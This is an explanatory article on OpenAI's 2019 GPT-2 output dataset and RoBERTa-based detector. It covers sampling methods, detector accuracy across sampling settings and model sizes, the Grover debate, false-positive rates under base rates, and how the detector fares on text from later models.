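# OpenAI's GPT-2 Output Detector and Output Dataset

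## GPT-2's staged release and the dataset of its outputs

GPT-2 is a language model that the AI developer OpenAI announced in February 2019. It writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In May 2019 OpenAI published a large set of GPT-2 texts and human-written web pages so that researchers could study how to tell the two apart. In November 2019 OpenAI released a classifier that detects GPT-2's texts. It had built the classifier on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook AI that reads and sorts text but does not generate it.

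How well such a detector works depends heavily on how the model generated the text. A model can pick its next word in several ways, each of which leaves different statistical traces.

### The model and its four stages

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in a text from the ones before it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each a frequent word or a piece of a rarer one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

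Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally of users' votes, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. WebText contained slightly over eight million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI and others later used it as the sample of human writing when they tested detectors.

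GPT-2 came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Early papers and files list these models as 117M, 345M, 762M and 1542M because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters.

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In February it released only the smallest model, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing at scale. The 355M model followed in May, when OpenAI began to use the term "staged release" for putting out smaller versions first and giving people time to look at the effects before the next one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits. OpenAI released the 774M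 model in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The 1.5B model came last, on 5 November according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI released the RoBERTa detector with it and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

### Drawing the next token

Suppose GPT-2 has to continue the words "The dog slept on the", and it gives "floor" a probability of 30%, "sofa" 20% and "bed" 10% (the numbers are invented). The next 37 most likely tokens share 25%, and the other 50,217 tokens in the vocabulary share the last 15%.

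Sampling at temperature 1 takes these probabilities as they stand. "Floor" comes up in about 30 draws out of 100. In about 15 draws out of 100 the sentence goes on with one of the 50,217 outsiders, each of them very unlikely by itself. The temperature is a number *t* by which the program divides the model's raw scores *u* before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

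At *t* = 1 the division changes nothing. Below 1 it shifts probability towards the tokens that were likely already.

Top-K 40 sampling picks only from the 40 most likely tokens. In the example, those 40 have a combined probability of 85%, so the program divides each token's probability by 0.85 so that they add up to 100%. This raises "floor" to about 35% and "sofa" to about 24%.

Nucleus sampling, or Top-P, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*. With *p* = 0.6, the set in the example is "floor", "sofa" and "bed", with probabilities rescaled to 50%, 33% and 17%. The size of the set varies by position. After "The United States of", the token "America" might have a probability of 97%. The set would then contain only "America" even at *p* = 0.95, a more usual setting, while Top-K 40 would include 39 other tokens.

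In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling because they were unhappy with both alternatives. Unlikely tokens have enough combined probability that a program sampling from the full distribution will eventually pick an odd one, after which the text tends to become incoherent. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens avoids most of that, but makes the text blander and more predictable than human prose.

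### What the dataset contains

OpenAI's dataset has 250,000 human-written WebText documents for training a detector. For each of the four model sizes, it also has 250,000 training texts generated at temperature 1 and another 250,000 generated with Top-K 40. Each set has a further 5,000 texts for validation (choosing between versions of a detector) and 5,000 for the final test. The nine sets of 260,000 total 2.34 million texts. According to Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-2-output-dataset*, an index entry for the project, the repository dates from 3 May 2019 and has an MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

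The dataset was especially useful in May 2019 because only OpenAI's chosen partners had access to the two largest models, while anyone could download half a million training texts generated by each model.

OpenAI also added samples from a 1.5B model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) on Amazon reviews so that it would write product reviews. Because WebText consists of other people's pages, the README (the repository's front page) includes an email address for anyone who believes their work is in WebText and wants it removed.

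The README lists no nucleus samples for the four main models. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, a survey from the following year, does include a nucleus set of the same size in its table of the WebText data, so some researchers evidently had one. <br>

It is unclear whether GPT-2 was trained on the dataset's human texts. In the README, OpenAI describes them as coming from "the WebText test set", which should mean pages not used to train GPT-2, but the main file has "train" in its name. A user asked whether it holds WebText training data, and the question was still open in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/gpt-2-output-dataset issues and pull requests*, a list of queries about the repository. Most likely, "train" refers to training a detector. Radford and colleagues held back 5% of WebText, roughly 400,000 documents, which is enough to supply all 260,000 human texts, and Holtzman and colleagues,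 who took text openings from WebText, call their portion "held-out". However, in its May update, OpenAI calls the documents a subset of the corpus "used to train GPT-2". The difference could matter for any detector that relies on GPT-2's own probabilities, because a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on.

In *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021) found that many of the dataset's texts, both human and machine, were website menus, error messages, source code or gibberish. Filtering out this material and very short texts removed about 24% of the human training documents and between 14% and 26% of the machine texts in the four sets they used. Their own detectors scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher on the remaining texts.

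Fröhling and Zubiaga also describe the machine texts as unconditional, meaning that GPT-2 wrote them without a prompt. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) point out that with Top-K 40, every such text must begin with one of the same 40 tokens. A detector can score well by learning this pattern, without having learned much about machine prose.

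### Counting words

Clark, Radford and Wu, all at OpenAI, published results for two simple detectors with the dataset, as baselines for other researchers to beat. The better one looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It turns each text into a long list of numbers by a weighting scheme with the name TF-IDF, short for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". In its plainest form the weight of a word *w* in a document *d* is

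$$\text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number of documents that contain the word. "The" occurs in nearly every document, so its weight is close to zero however often it turns up. For a pair such as "prime minister", if it occurs in one document out of a hundred, each use counts about 4.6 times (the natural logarithm of 100). A logistic regression then learns a coefficient for every word and pair, adds up the results for a text and converts the sum into a probability that a machine wrote it.

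Clark and colleagues report these accuracies, that is, the share of all test texts, human and machine, that the baseline labelled correctly:

| GPT-2 size | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.29% | 96.79% |
| 355M | 88.94% | 95.22% |
| 774M | 77.16% | 94.43% |
| 1.5B | 74.31% | 92.69% |

Guessing would give 50%. These accuracies are high for a method that doesn't analyze grammar or meaning, though at temperature 1 it still misclassifies about one text in four for the largest model. Accuracy is also about 15 points lower on texts of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph.

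The Top-K column is higher throughout, by 18 points for the 1.5B model. Clark and colleagues trace part of the gap to parts of speech, because GPT-2 uses too few proper nouns and too many pronouns when the unlikely tokens are removed. Ippolito and colleagues found a similar distortion across the whole vocabulary. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of their Top-K texts, while human writing needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. People do not notice this distortion, and the trained student raters in that study were right 64% of the time on Top-K text and 71% on text from the full distribution, whereas machine detection is more accurate on Top-K text.

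Ippolito and colleagues also tested a word-count classifier on text from the 774M model. It scored 79% on Top-K 40 text and 59% at temperature 1, compared with OpenAI's 94% and 77%. Their test was harder because they cut every excerpt to 192 tokens, started each machine text with the same token as a human one, which removes the first-token shortcut, and counted only single tokens. OpenAI's higher scores are therefore partly due to its long, unprompted texts.

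### Asking how probable a text is

Researchers call the other baseline "zero-shot" detection because it needs no training on labelled examples. It runs a text through GPT-2, adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to each token, and compares the total with a threshold. Its accuracy on Top-K 40 texts was 81.8%, well below that of the word-counting baseline. Larger GPT-2 models were not much better detectors than small ones, and the 1.5B model did rather badly at detecting text from the smallest model.

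The sampling method determines which side of the threshold is suspicious. Clark and colleagues found that temperature 1 texts were less probable than human ones, while Top-K 40 texts were more probable. Holtzman and colleagues measured the difference on the 774M model using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Human text averaged 12.38. Sampling from the full distribution gave 22.73 because it allows so many tokens outside the 40 most likely, and Top-K 40, which excludes them, gave 6.88. Human text falls in between because writers use surprising words fairly often, but usually ones that fit.

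A rule that flags improbable text will catch temperature 1 output but pass Top-K output as human, and a rule that flags probable text will do the opposite. Fröhling and Zubiaga found a similar problem with a detector that used features such as sentence structure and repetition. After training on Top-K text from the smallest model, it was 93% accurate on other Top-K text from that model but only 34% accurate on the model's temperature 1 text, which is worse than random guessing.

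With the zero-shot method, Ippolito and colleagues got 63% on nucleus text at *p* = 0.96, about the same as their 61% on Top-K and 65% on the full distribution. All three scores are too low to be much use. Nucleus text should have been harder to detect, since its perplexity at *p* = 0.95 was 13.13, very near the human figure.

### The Amazon reviews

The fine-tuned samples made it possible to test the word counter on a different kind of writing, reviews. On Top-K 40 texts, its detection rate fell from 92.7% for the ordinary 1.5B model to 70.2% for the fine-tuned one. Clark and colleagues attribute about half of this 22.5-point drop to the shortness of the reviews, which leaves about 11 points for the change in subject and style. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) gives a median length of 115 words for the human reviews and 141 for the machine ones from nucleus sampling.

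The zero-shot method's accuracy fell less on Top-K 40 reviews, from 81.8% to 76.2%. At temperature 1 it fell by 13 points, to 63.2%. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* gives a figure of 76% for fine-tuned output. This is the zero-shot result for Top-K 40, and it should not be paired with the word counter's 92.7% as if both came from one detector. With Top-K 40, the word counter is about 11 points more accurate than the zero-shot method on ordinary GPT-2 text but about 6 points less accurate on reviews. One plausible reason is that the word counter's coefficients came from WebText vocabulary, which is a poor guide to how people write product reviews.

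## How the RoBERTa detector was built and what it scored

OpenAI built its released detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which had already learned a good deal about English, to sort texts into two classes. The word counter and the zero-shot threshold, by contrast, each depend on one simple statistic. On temperature 1 text from the 1.5B model, a RoBERTa detector could reach almost 97% accuracy, compared with 74% for the word counter. But a detector trained on text from one sampling method could fail completely on text from another.

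### From RoBERTa to a detector

RoBERTa was trained to fill gaps in English text. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) followed the method used for BERT, an earlier model from Google, but trained for longer and on ten times as much text. A program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces most of these with a blank, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged. The model has to predict the original tokens, and can use the words on both sides of a gap to do so.

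Liu and colleagues used 160 gigabytes of text, including 76 gigabytes of news articles and 38 gigabytes of OpenWebText, a public re-creation of WebText. So RoBERTa had already trained on a great many pages of the sort that stand for human writing in OpenAI's dataset. It also splits text into tokens by the scheme that Radford and colleagues introduced for GPT-2. (OpenAI's report says that the two models do not share a tokenizer, which is hard to square with this.)

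RoBERTa comes in a base version with 125 million parameters and a large one with about 355 million, and OpenAI made a detector from each. The model turns every token of a text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base version, that reflects the token's context. To make a classifier, OpenAI added a small output layer that reads the list belonging to a marker at the start of the text and computes two scores, *z*<sub>fake</sub> and *z*<sub>real</sub>. A formula like the one for GPT-2's next token converts them into a probability:

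$$p_{\text{fake}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{fake}})}{\exp(z_{\text{fake}})+\exp(z_{\text{real}})}$$

If *z*<sub>fake</sub> is 1 and *z*<sub>real</sub> is 0, the detector gives the text a 73% probability of being fake and 27% of being real. It chooses the label with the higher probability. In an example on the model card written by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, OpenAI's base detector labels "Hello world! Is this content AI-generated?" as "Real" with a score of 0.80.

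Before fine-tuning, the output layer's scores are meaningless. The program then feeds the model WebText documents and GPT-2 texts with their correct labels, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of those labels. OpenAI took all the machine texts for its released detectors from the 1.5B model. According to the instructions accompanying the code, OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, these texts were a mixture of temperature 1 and nucleus samples.

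OpenAI also published its training script, but did not document the exact settings used to produce the released weights (the trained parameters). By default, the script fine-tunes the base model on batches of 24 texts, cut to 128 tokens each, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00002. Its default machine texts are Top-K 40 samples, which the described mixture does not include, so OpenAI must have changed at least that setting. It may well have used another option, which combines the temperature 1 and nucleus files and uses every WebText document twice to keep the two classes equal. The script checks accuracy on the validation texts after each pass and keeps the most accurate version.

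### The test behind "approximately 95%"

OpenAI reported that the classifier detects text from the 1.5B model with "approximately 95% accuracy". Each test used 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, none of them from the training data, so 95% accuracy means about 9,500 correct labels. The examples were 510 tokens long, or roughly 360 English words, which is the most RoBERTa can process at once because its 512-token limit includes a start and an end marker.

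With 10,000 texts, a score of 95% would vary by chance by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The test conditions matter far more. The texts were long, the human ones came from the same collection as the training examples, and the machine ones came from a model that OpenAI could sample without limit.

An outside group, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2020), later got a lower score with a similar detector in *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on half a million texts from OpenAI's dataset, with nucleus samples from the 1.5B model as the machine-written half. The detector was 90.1% accurate on 10,000 test texts, compared with 85.1% for BERT. They used the smaller RoBERTa and their own training settings, so their result does not contradict OpenAI's 95%, but it suggests that others can't expect that accuracy from the method without further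 care.

### Training on one sampling method and testing on another

OpenAI's report includes a 12-by-12 table of accuracies for RoBERTa-large. OpenAI trained a detector for each combination of the four GPT-2 sizes and the three sampling methods, then tested every detector on all twelve kinds of text. The results for the 1.5B model show how much the sampling method matters:

- A detector trained on Top-K 40 text scored 99.1% on other Top-K 40 text and 50.2% on temperature 1 text.
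- A detector trained on temperature 1 text scored 96.6% on its own kind and 70.8% on Top-K 40 text.
- A detector trained on nucleus text scored 94.4%, 96.4% and 96.0% on the three kinds.

The same detector has both the best and the worst score in the list. Half of the test texts are human-written, so a detector that labels every text as human would score exactly 50%, which is indistinguishable from the worst score of 50.2%.

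The likely reason is that Top-K 40 text is more predictable than human writing and temperature 1 text is less predictable, as described earlier. This is an inference, since RoBERTa does not compute GPT-2's probabilities and can only pick up patterns that go along with them, such as a shortage of rare words. A detector trained on Top-K text can do very well by treating predictable text as fake. Temperature 1 text then looks even less fake than human writing, so nearly all of it passes. By the same reasoning, the detector trained on temperature 1 text should score about 50% on Top-K text, but it scored 70.8%, so it must have learned other signs too.

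Ippolito and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT. With the same kind of 192-token excerpts that they had used for their word counter, they got these accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on Top-K 40 | Tested on nucleus | Tested on full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K 40 | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Full distribution (temperature 1) | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
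| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

They also recorded the average probability each detector gave that a text was machine-generated. Because half the texts were machine-written, this average should be close to 50%. The detector trained on Top-K text averaged 14.5% on the full-distribution test, and the detector trained on the full distribution averaged 7.3% on the Top-K test. Both classified most of the unfamiliar machine text as human-written, which fits the explanation above.

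In both studies, the detector trained on nucleus text generalized best to the other kinds. Where the model is unsure, nucleus sampling leaves many more than 40 tokens to choose from, so a detector has to find subtler signs than a shortage of rare words. OpenAI found nucleus text the hardest to classify, and wrote in its instructions that the released mixture "should generalize well" to other sampling methods. The nucleus detector's results make that plausible, though the instructions include no score for the mixture itself. Leaving out Top-K text may have been sensible, because in Ippolito and colleagues' test, the detector trained on an equal mix did better than the nucleus detector on Top-K text but 6 to 7 points worse on the other two kinds.

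The 99.1% on Top-K text should also be adjusted downward for the first-token shortcut. A detector that Ippolito and colleagues trained on only the first two tokens of unprompted Top-K texts was about 90% accurate. Starting each machine text with one human token cut this to about 65%. With 192 tokens, the same change still lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

Sampling also affects the detection of text from models newer than GPT-2. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested recent detectors on text that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B generated under 37 settings. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, fell from 0.99 to 0.01 in some settings. Guessing gives 0.5, so at 0.01 a detector almost always scores the human text higher. The worst-affected detectors need no labelled training texts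 and assume that human writing is more surprising than machine writing. In this dataset, too, temperature 1 text had a higher average perplexity than human text, 38 against 14.

### Larger generators and shorter texts

The size of the GPT-2 model that supplied the training texts also affected accuracy. When OpenAI trained a detector on nucleus samples from the smallest model and tested it on nucleus samples from the largest, accuracy was 79.3%, at least 15 points lower than the detector trained on the 1.5B model's nucleus samples achieved on any of the three kinds of text. This suggests that a detector trained on today's largest model would do poorly on text from a larger one. Detectors trained on a large model's output did well on text from smaller models, so OpenAI used the 1.5B model's texts to train the released detector. It still expected detection to become harder as models grew.

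Accuracy also depends on length, because a short passage contains little evidence that the mix of words is slightly off. OpenAI's large detector reached about 90% at 100 tokens, or roughly 70 words, and did better on longer texts. The example on the model card has only about ten tokens, so its score of 0.80 illustrates the output format but is weak evidence of who wrote the text. Ippolito and colleagues found a steeper rise with BERT, from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens, for both nucleus and full-distribution text generated without a prompt.

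OpenAI tried two changes to the training to make the detector more robust. The first cut the training texts to random lengths, so that the model trained on short passages as well as long ones. This clearly improved accuracy on short texts. The second, word dropout, replaced a share of the training tokens with a placeholder so that the detector would not rely too heavily on particular words. Word dropout produced smaller gains. Both are options in the training script and are off by default.

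### The disagreement with the makers of Grover

A few months before OpenAI chose RoBERTa, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself. They based this on results with Grover, a language model for writing news articles built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI instead found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa was consistently more accurate at detecting GPT-2's text than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size.

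Zellers and colleagues gave each detector 5,000 human articles and 5,000 Grover articles to learn from, then tested it on 8,000 others. The largest Grover, called Grover-Mega, did much better on its own articles than any other model did. The table lists their results, with a later one from Zhong and colleagues in the last row:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on Grover-Mega's articles |
|---|---|---|
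| Grover-Mega | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355M | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 68.0% |
| Grover-Base | 124M | 71.3% |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 80.7% |

Their explanation starts from the tokens that nucleus sampling leaves out. With a threshold of 0.96, the generator never picks a token from the least likely 4% of its distribution. Human writers know nothing of this limit. If each human token has a 96% chance of falling inside it, the chance that *n* tokens in a row all do is

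$$0.96^n$$

which is about 1.7% for a passage of 100 tokens and practically zero for a full article. A long text without a single such outlier is therefore almost certainly from the machine. But only the generator's own probabilities show exactly where the cut-off lies, and BERT's picture of which words are likely is different. Zellers and colleagues support this with the finding that the threshold that made articles hardest to detect was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large.

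OpenAI's explanation is that a detector does not need to generate text, so it can use the whole passage, as RoBERTa does, which should help it judge the passage. A model that generates text from left to right can use only the words before each position. But RoBERTa was also trained on about four times as much text as GPT-2, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of using the whole passage.

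The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zellers and colleagues could not have tested RoBERTa, which appeared two months after their paper, so they used BERT, a weaker bidirectional model. OpenAI compared models of equal size, and the large RoBERTa has 355 million parameters, so its result does not show that RoBERTa would beat the full 1.5B GPT-2 at recognising that model's text. The two studies also used very different amounts of training data. OpenAI had 250,000 machine-generated texts for every combination of model and sampling method.

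The result from Zhong and colleagues is the most useful here because they tested RoBERTa on articles written by Grover. RoBERTa-base beat Grover-Base by more than 9 points and roughly matched Grover-Large, a model almost three times its size. A good detector evidently doesn't have to be related to the generator. Part of RoBERTa's strength may come from the 76 gigabytes of news in its training data, which Liu and colleagues compare to Grover's. Grover-Mega is still 11 points ahead, but it is twelve times as large as RoBERTa-base. Zhong and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of its size and because it had written the articles. None of these studies tested a RoBERTa-style model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to size.

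It is also uncertain how well Grover detects text from other models. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), an essay in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers reported that it flagged news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without training on GPT-2's text. But *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) cites a later study by Uchendu and colleagues, in which Grover failed to recognise text from models other than itself.

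The disagreement matters for whether developers should publish their models. Zellers and colleagues argued that if a generator is its own best detector, keeping it private leaves everyone else with little defence against its misuse. OpenAI's result weakens that argument, because a detector built on RoBERTa needs only samples of the generator's text. A developer can publish those samples without releasing the model, as OpenAI did in May 2019 for the two largest versions of GPT-2.

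## What 95 percent accuracy means, and how the detector does on later models' text

OpenAI's 95% figure is the share of texts the detector labeled correctly in a test where GPT-2 wrote half of them. A teacher or editor needs two other numbers: the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged as machine-written, and the chance that a flagged text is machine-written. That chance also depends on how common machine-written texts are among those checked. When they are rare, even a 95% accurate detector flags more human-written texts than machine-written ones. On text from the language models of 2025, OpenAI's detector did little better than guessing.

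### From accuracy to false accusations

When half the test texts are human, accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts the detector catches (the true positive rate) and the share of human texts it passes. An accuracy of 95% could mean that the detector misclassifies 5% of each, that it catches 99% of machine texts but wrongly flags 9% of human ones, or that it catches 91% and wrongly flags 1%. OpenAI announced only an overall rate of about 95%, so the example here assumes a 5% error rate for both machine and human texts.

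Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 100 of them had a machine write theirs. The detector catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the other 900, which is 45 honest students, so 32% of its flags are wrong. If only 10 students used a machine, the detector catches nine or ten of them and flags about 50 honest ones, and 84% of its flags are wrong. The detector is the same in both cases, but in the second there are far more human texts for each machine text. If π is the share of machine texts, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

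$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\text{TPR}\,\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Machine texts in 1,000 | Errors each way | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

The first row has the same mix as OpenAI's test, and it is the only one where "95% accurate" means what most people would take it to mean. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how the detector's errors divide between missed machine texts and wrongly flagged human texts. A detector that catches 91% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts is 95% accurate on a half-and-half test, and so is one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 9%. When only 10 texts in 1,000 are machine-written,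 52% of the first detector's flags are wrong, compared with 90% of the second's.

In August 2019, three months before it released the detector, OpenAI wrote that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy on many kinds of generated text, and that the methods of the time reached only the low to mid-90s. The post gives no calculation for the 99.9% to 99.99% range, but the last two rows of the table suggest why it is reasonable. In November OpenAI judged the detector's 95% accuracy too low for it to be used alone. It wanted people to combine the detector with metadata (information about where a text came from), human judgement and public education.

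A flag is still useful evidence. If 10 texts in 1,000 are machine-written, a flag raises the chance that a given text is one of them from 1% to 16%, which may be enough reason to look more closely. An investigator can learn more from several texts by one source. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI reports that detectors did poorly on this output but could still give experts reasonable suspicion that somebody was generating text. If an account has posted 20 texts and the detector flags 10, a 5% false positive rate would explain only about one of those flags. This assumes that the errors are independent, but one person's style may well trigger the same error every time.

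### ChatGPT's medical abstracts

An early test of the detector on a later model's text looked promising. For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), Gao, Howard and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, and asked it to write an abstract for each in the journal's style. This was in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. They then ran the 50 real and 50 generated abstracts through the version of OpenAI's detector on Hugging Face's website, which gives each text a "fake" score.

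The AUROC was 0.94, so a randomly chosen generated abstract scored above a randomly chosen real one 94% of the time. The median score was 99.98% for the generated abstracts and 0.02% for the real ones. But a quarter of the generated abstracts scored 12.73% or less, so at the usual cut-off of 50%, the detector would have labeled at least that many as human-written.

The best cut-off was a 1.46% probability of being generated, so a journal editor would have to treat an abstract as suspect even when the detector gave it a 98% probability of being real. With this cut-off, the detector caught 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones, or 3 out of 50. If one submission in a hundred were generated, about 87% of the detector's flags would be wrong. These rates are probably optimistic, because Gao and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 100 abstracts on which they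 measured the rates. Three errors in 50 are also compatible with a true false positive rate from about 1% to 17%.

Human reviewers did worse than the detector. Four members of the team, who knew that the abstracts were a mix of real and generated, caught 68% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. The detector's scores did not differ significantly between the generated abstracts that the reviewers caught and those they missed. This suggests that people and the detector relied on different features, so using both might catch more, though Gao and colleagues did not test a combination. They also acknowledge that they covered only one field, used one prompt and took only ChatGPT's first answer.

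### Text from 2025 models

Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a much larger test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, with much worse results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. For each passage, they had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write one of similar length on the same topic. They compared a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text with three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero.

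To give each detector its best chance, they chose cut-offs that made the true positive rate exceed the false positive rate by as much as possible. The table gives the false positive rates at those cut-offs, with the range of RoBERTa's AUROC across the four models:

| Genre | RoBERTa, false positives | Worst commercial detector, false positives | RoBERTa, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 30.6% | 2.4% | 0.63–0.78 |
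| Restaurant reviews | 51.8% | 2.2% | 0.56–0.62 |
| Novels | 53.2% | 0.5% | 0.61–0.64 |
| Blogs | 64.9% | 0.5% | 0.57–0.58 |
| Résumés | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.40–0.53 |
| News | 77.8% | 1.0% | 0.40–0.47 |

RoBERTa flagged 85.7% of the news articles by GPT-4.1 and 77.8% of those by humans, a difference of only 8 points. (The 77.8% is one figure for all four models, so the difference is approximate.) When Jabarian and Imas used a stricter cut-off that allowed at most 1% false positives, RoBERTa missed 99.5% of GPT-4.1's passages. At that cut-off, it flagged human texts more often than machine texts, so a flag was weak evidence that a person had written the passage.

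An appendix describes the RoBERTa model as "the 2020 OpenAI detector fine-tuned on public GPT-2 outputs", in the base size. This is probably the base version of the detector OpenAI released in November 2019, though the appendix gives a different year and doesn't name the file.

Oddly, RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages at the ordinary cut-off of 50%, whereas nearly all of Gao and colleagues' real abstracts had scored close to zero. A program may have swapped the detector's "fake" and "real" outputs. If so, the detector really flagged 5% of the human passages and about 2% of GPT-4.1's. This is a guess, and it conflicts with Jabarian and Imas's statement that they kept the probability of the AI class. The detector is useless on these texts either way, but whether it flags nearly everybody or almost nobody matters to anyone who could be accused because of it.

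Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, does name the file he tested, OpenAI's base detector. He tested it on Kazakh, a language very different from the English it was trained on, because a university without a Kazakh tool might download it anyway. It flagged 11.8% of the human-written passages, including 22.7% of the student reports and essays, but only 16% to 20% of the machine-written ones. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, about 92% of the submissions it flagged would be human-written.

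The commercial detectors can detect text from recent models. At a cut-off of 50%, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1.3% of GPT-4.1's. Zero errors in 1,992 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, so Pangram may have been close to the standard that OpenAI set in 2019. GPTZero had a false positive rate of 0.7%. At that rate, if 10 in every 1,000 texts were machine-written, about 41% of its flags would be wrong. The human passages also came from public datasets, which the companies could have used in training.

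Later results support this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though a sample of 200 is too small to tell 99% from 99.9%. General-purpose models can now detect AI text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose in 55% of documents, compared with 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. False positive rates were near zero on 9,687 human documents, but rose on more recent writing, some of which may have been written by AI.

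### Retraining RoBERTa on newer text

The detector's failure seems to come mostly from its training data, because RoBERTa itself still works well after retraining. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, used four collections of human and machine text: IntelLabs (peer reviews of research papers), MAGE (ten kinds of writing, 27 models), FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five kinds of writing, 17 models). They trained a RoBERTa detector on each collection and tested it on all four, alongside OpenAI's 2019 detector off the shelf. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of machine texts caught when the detector may wrongly flag only 1% of human ones:

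| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 text (2019 detector) | 0.605, 11% | 0.725, 20% | 0.459, 1% | 0.511, 3% |
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3% | 0.785, 34% | 0.752, 26% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 53% | 0.982, 80% | 0.718, 4% | 0.787, 24% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83% | 0.551, 4% | 0.997, 92% | 0.828, 38% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89% | 0.605, 12% | 0.920, 4% | 0.976, 78% |

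Every retrained detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on its own collection. Most did badly on the other collections, though the AUROC does not always show it. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID, but caught only 4% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Peer reviews were an exception, with the detectors trained on FAID and MIRAGE catching 83% and 89% of the machine-written ones. The 2019 detector had a higher AUROC on MAGE than any detector trained on another collection, which Shen and colleagues attribute to MAGE containing text from models of GPT-2's generation.

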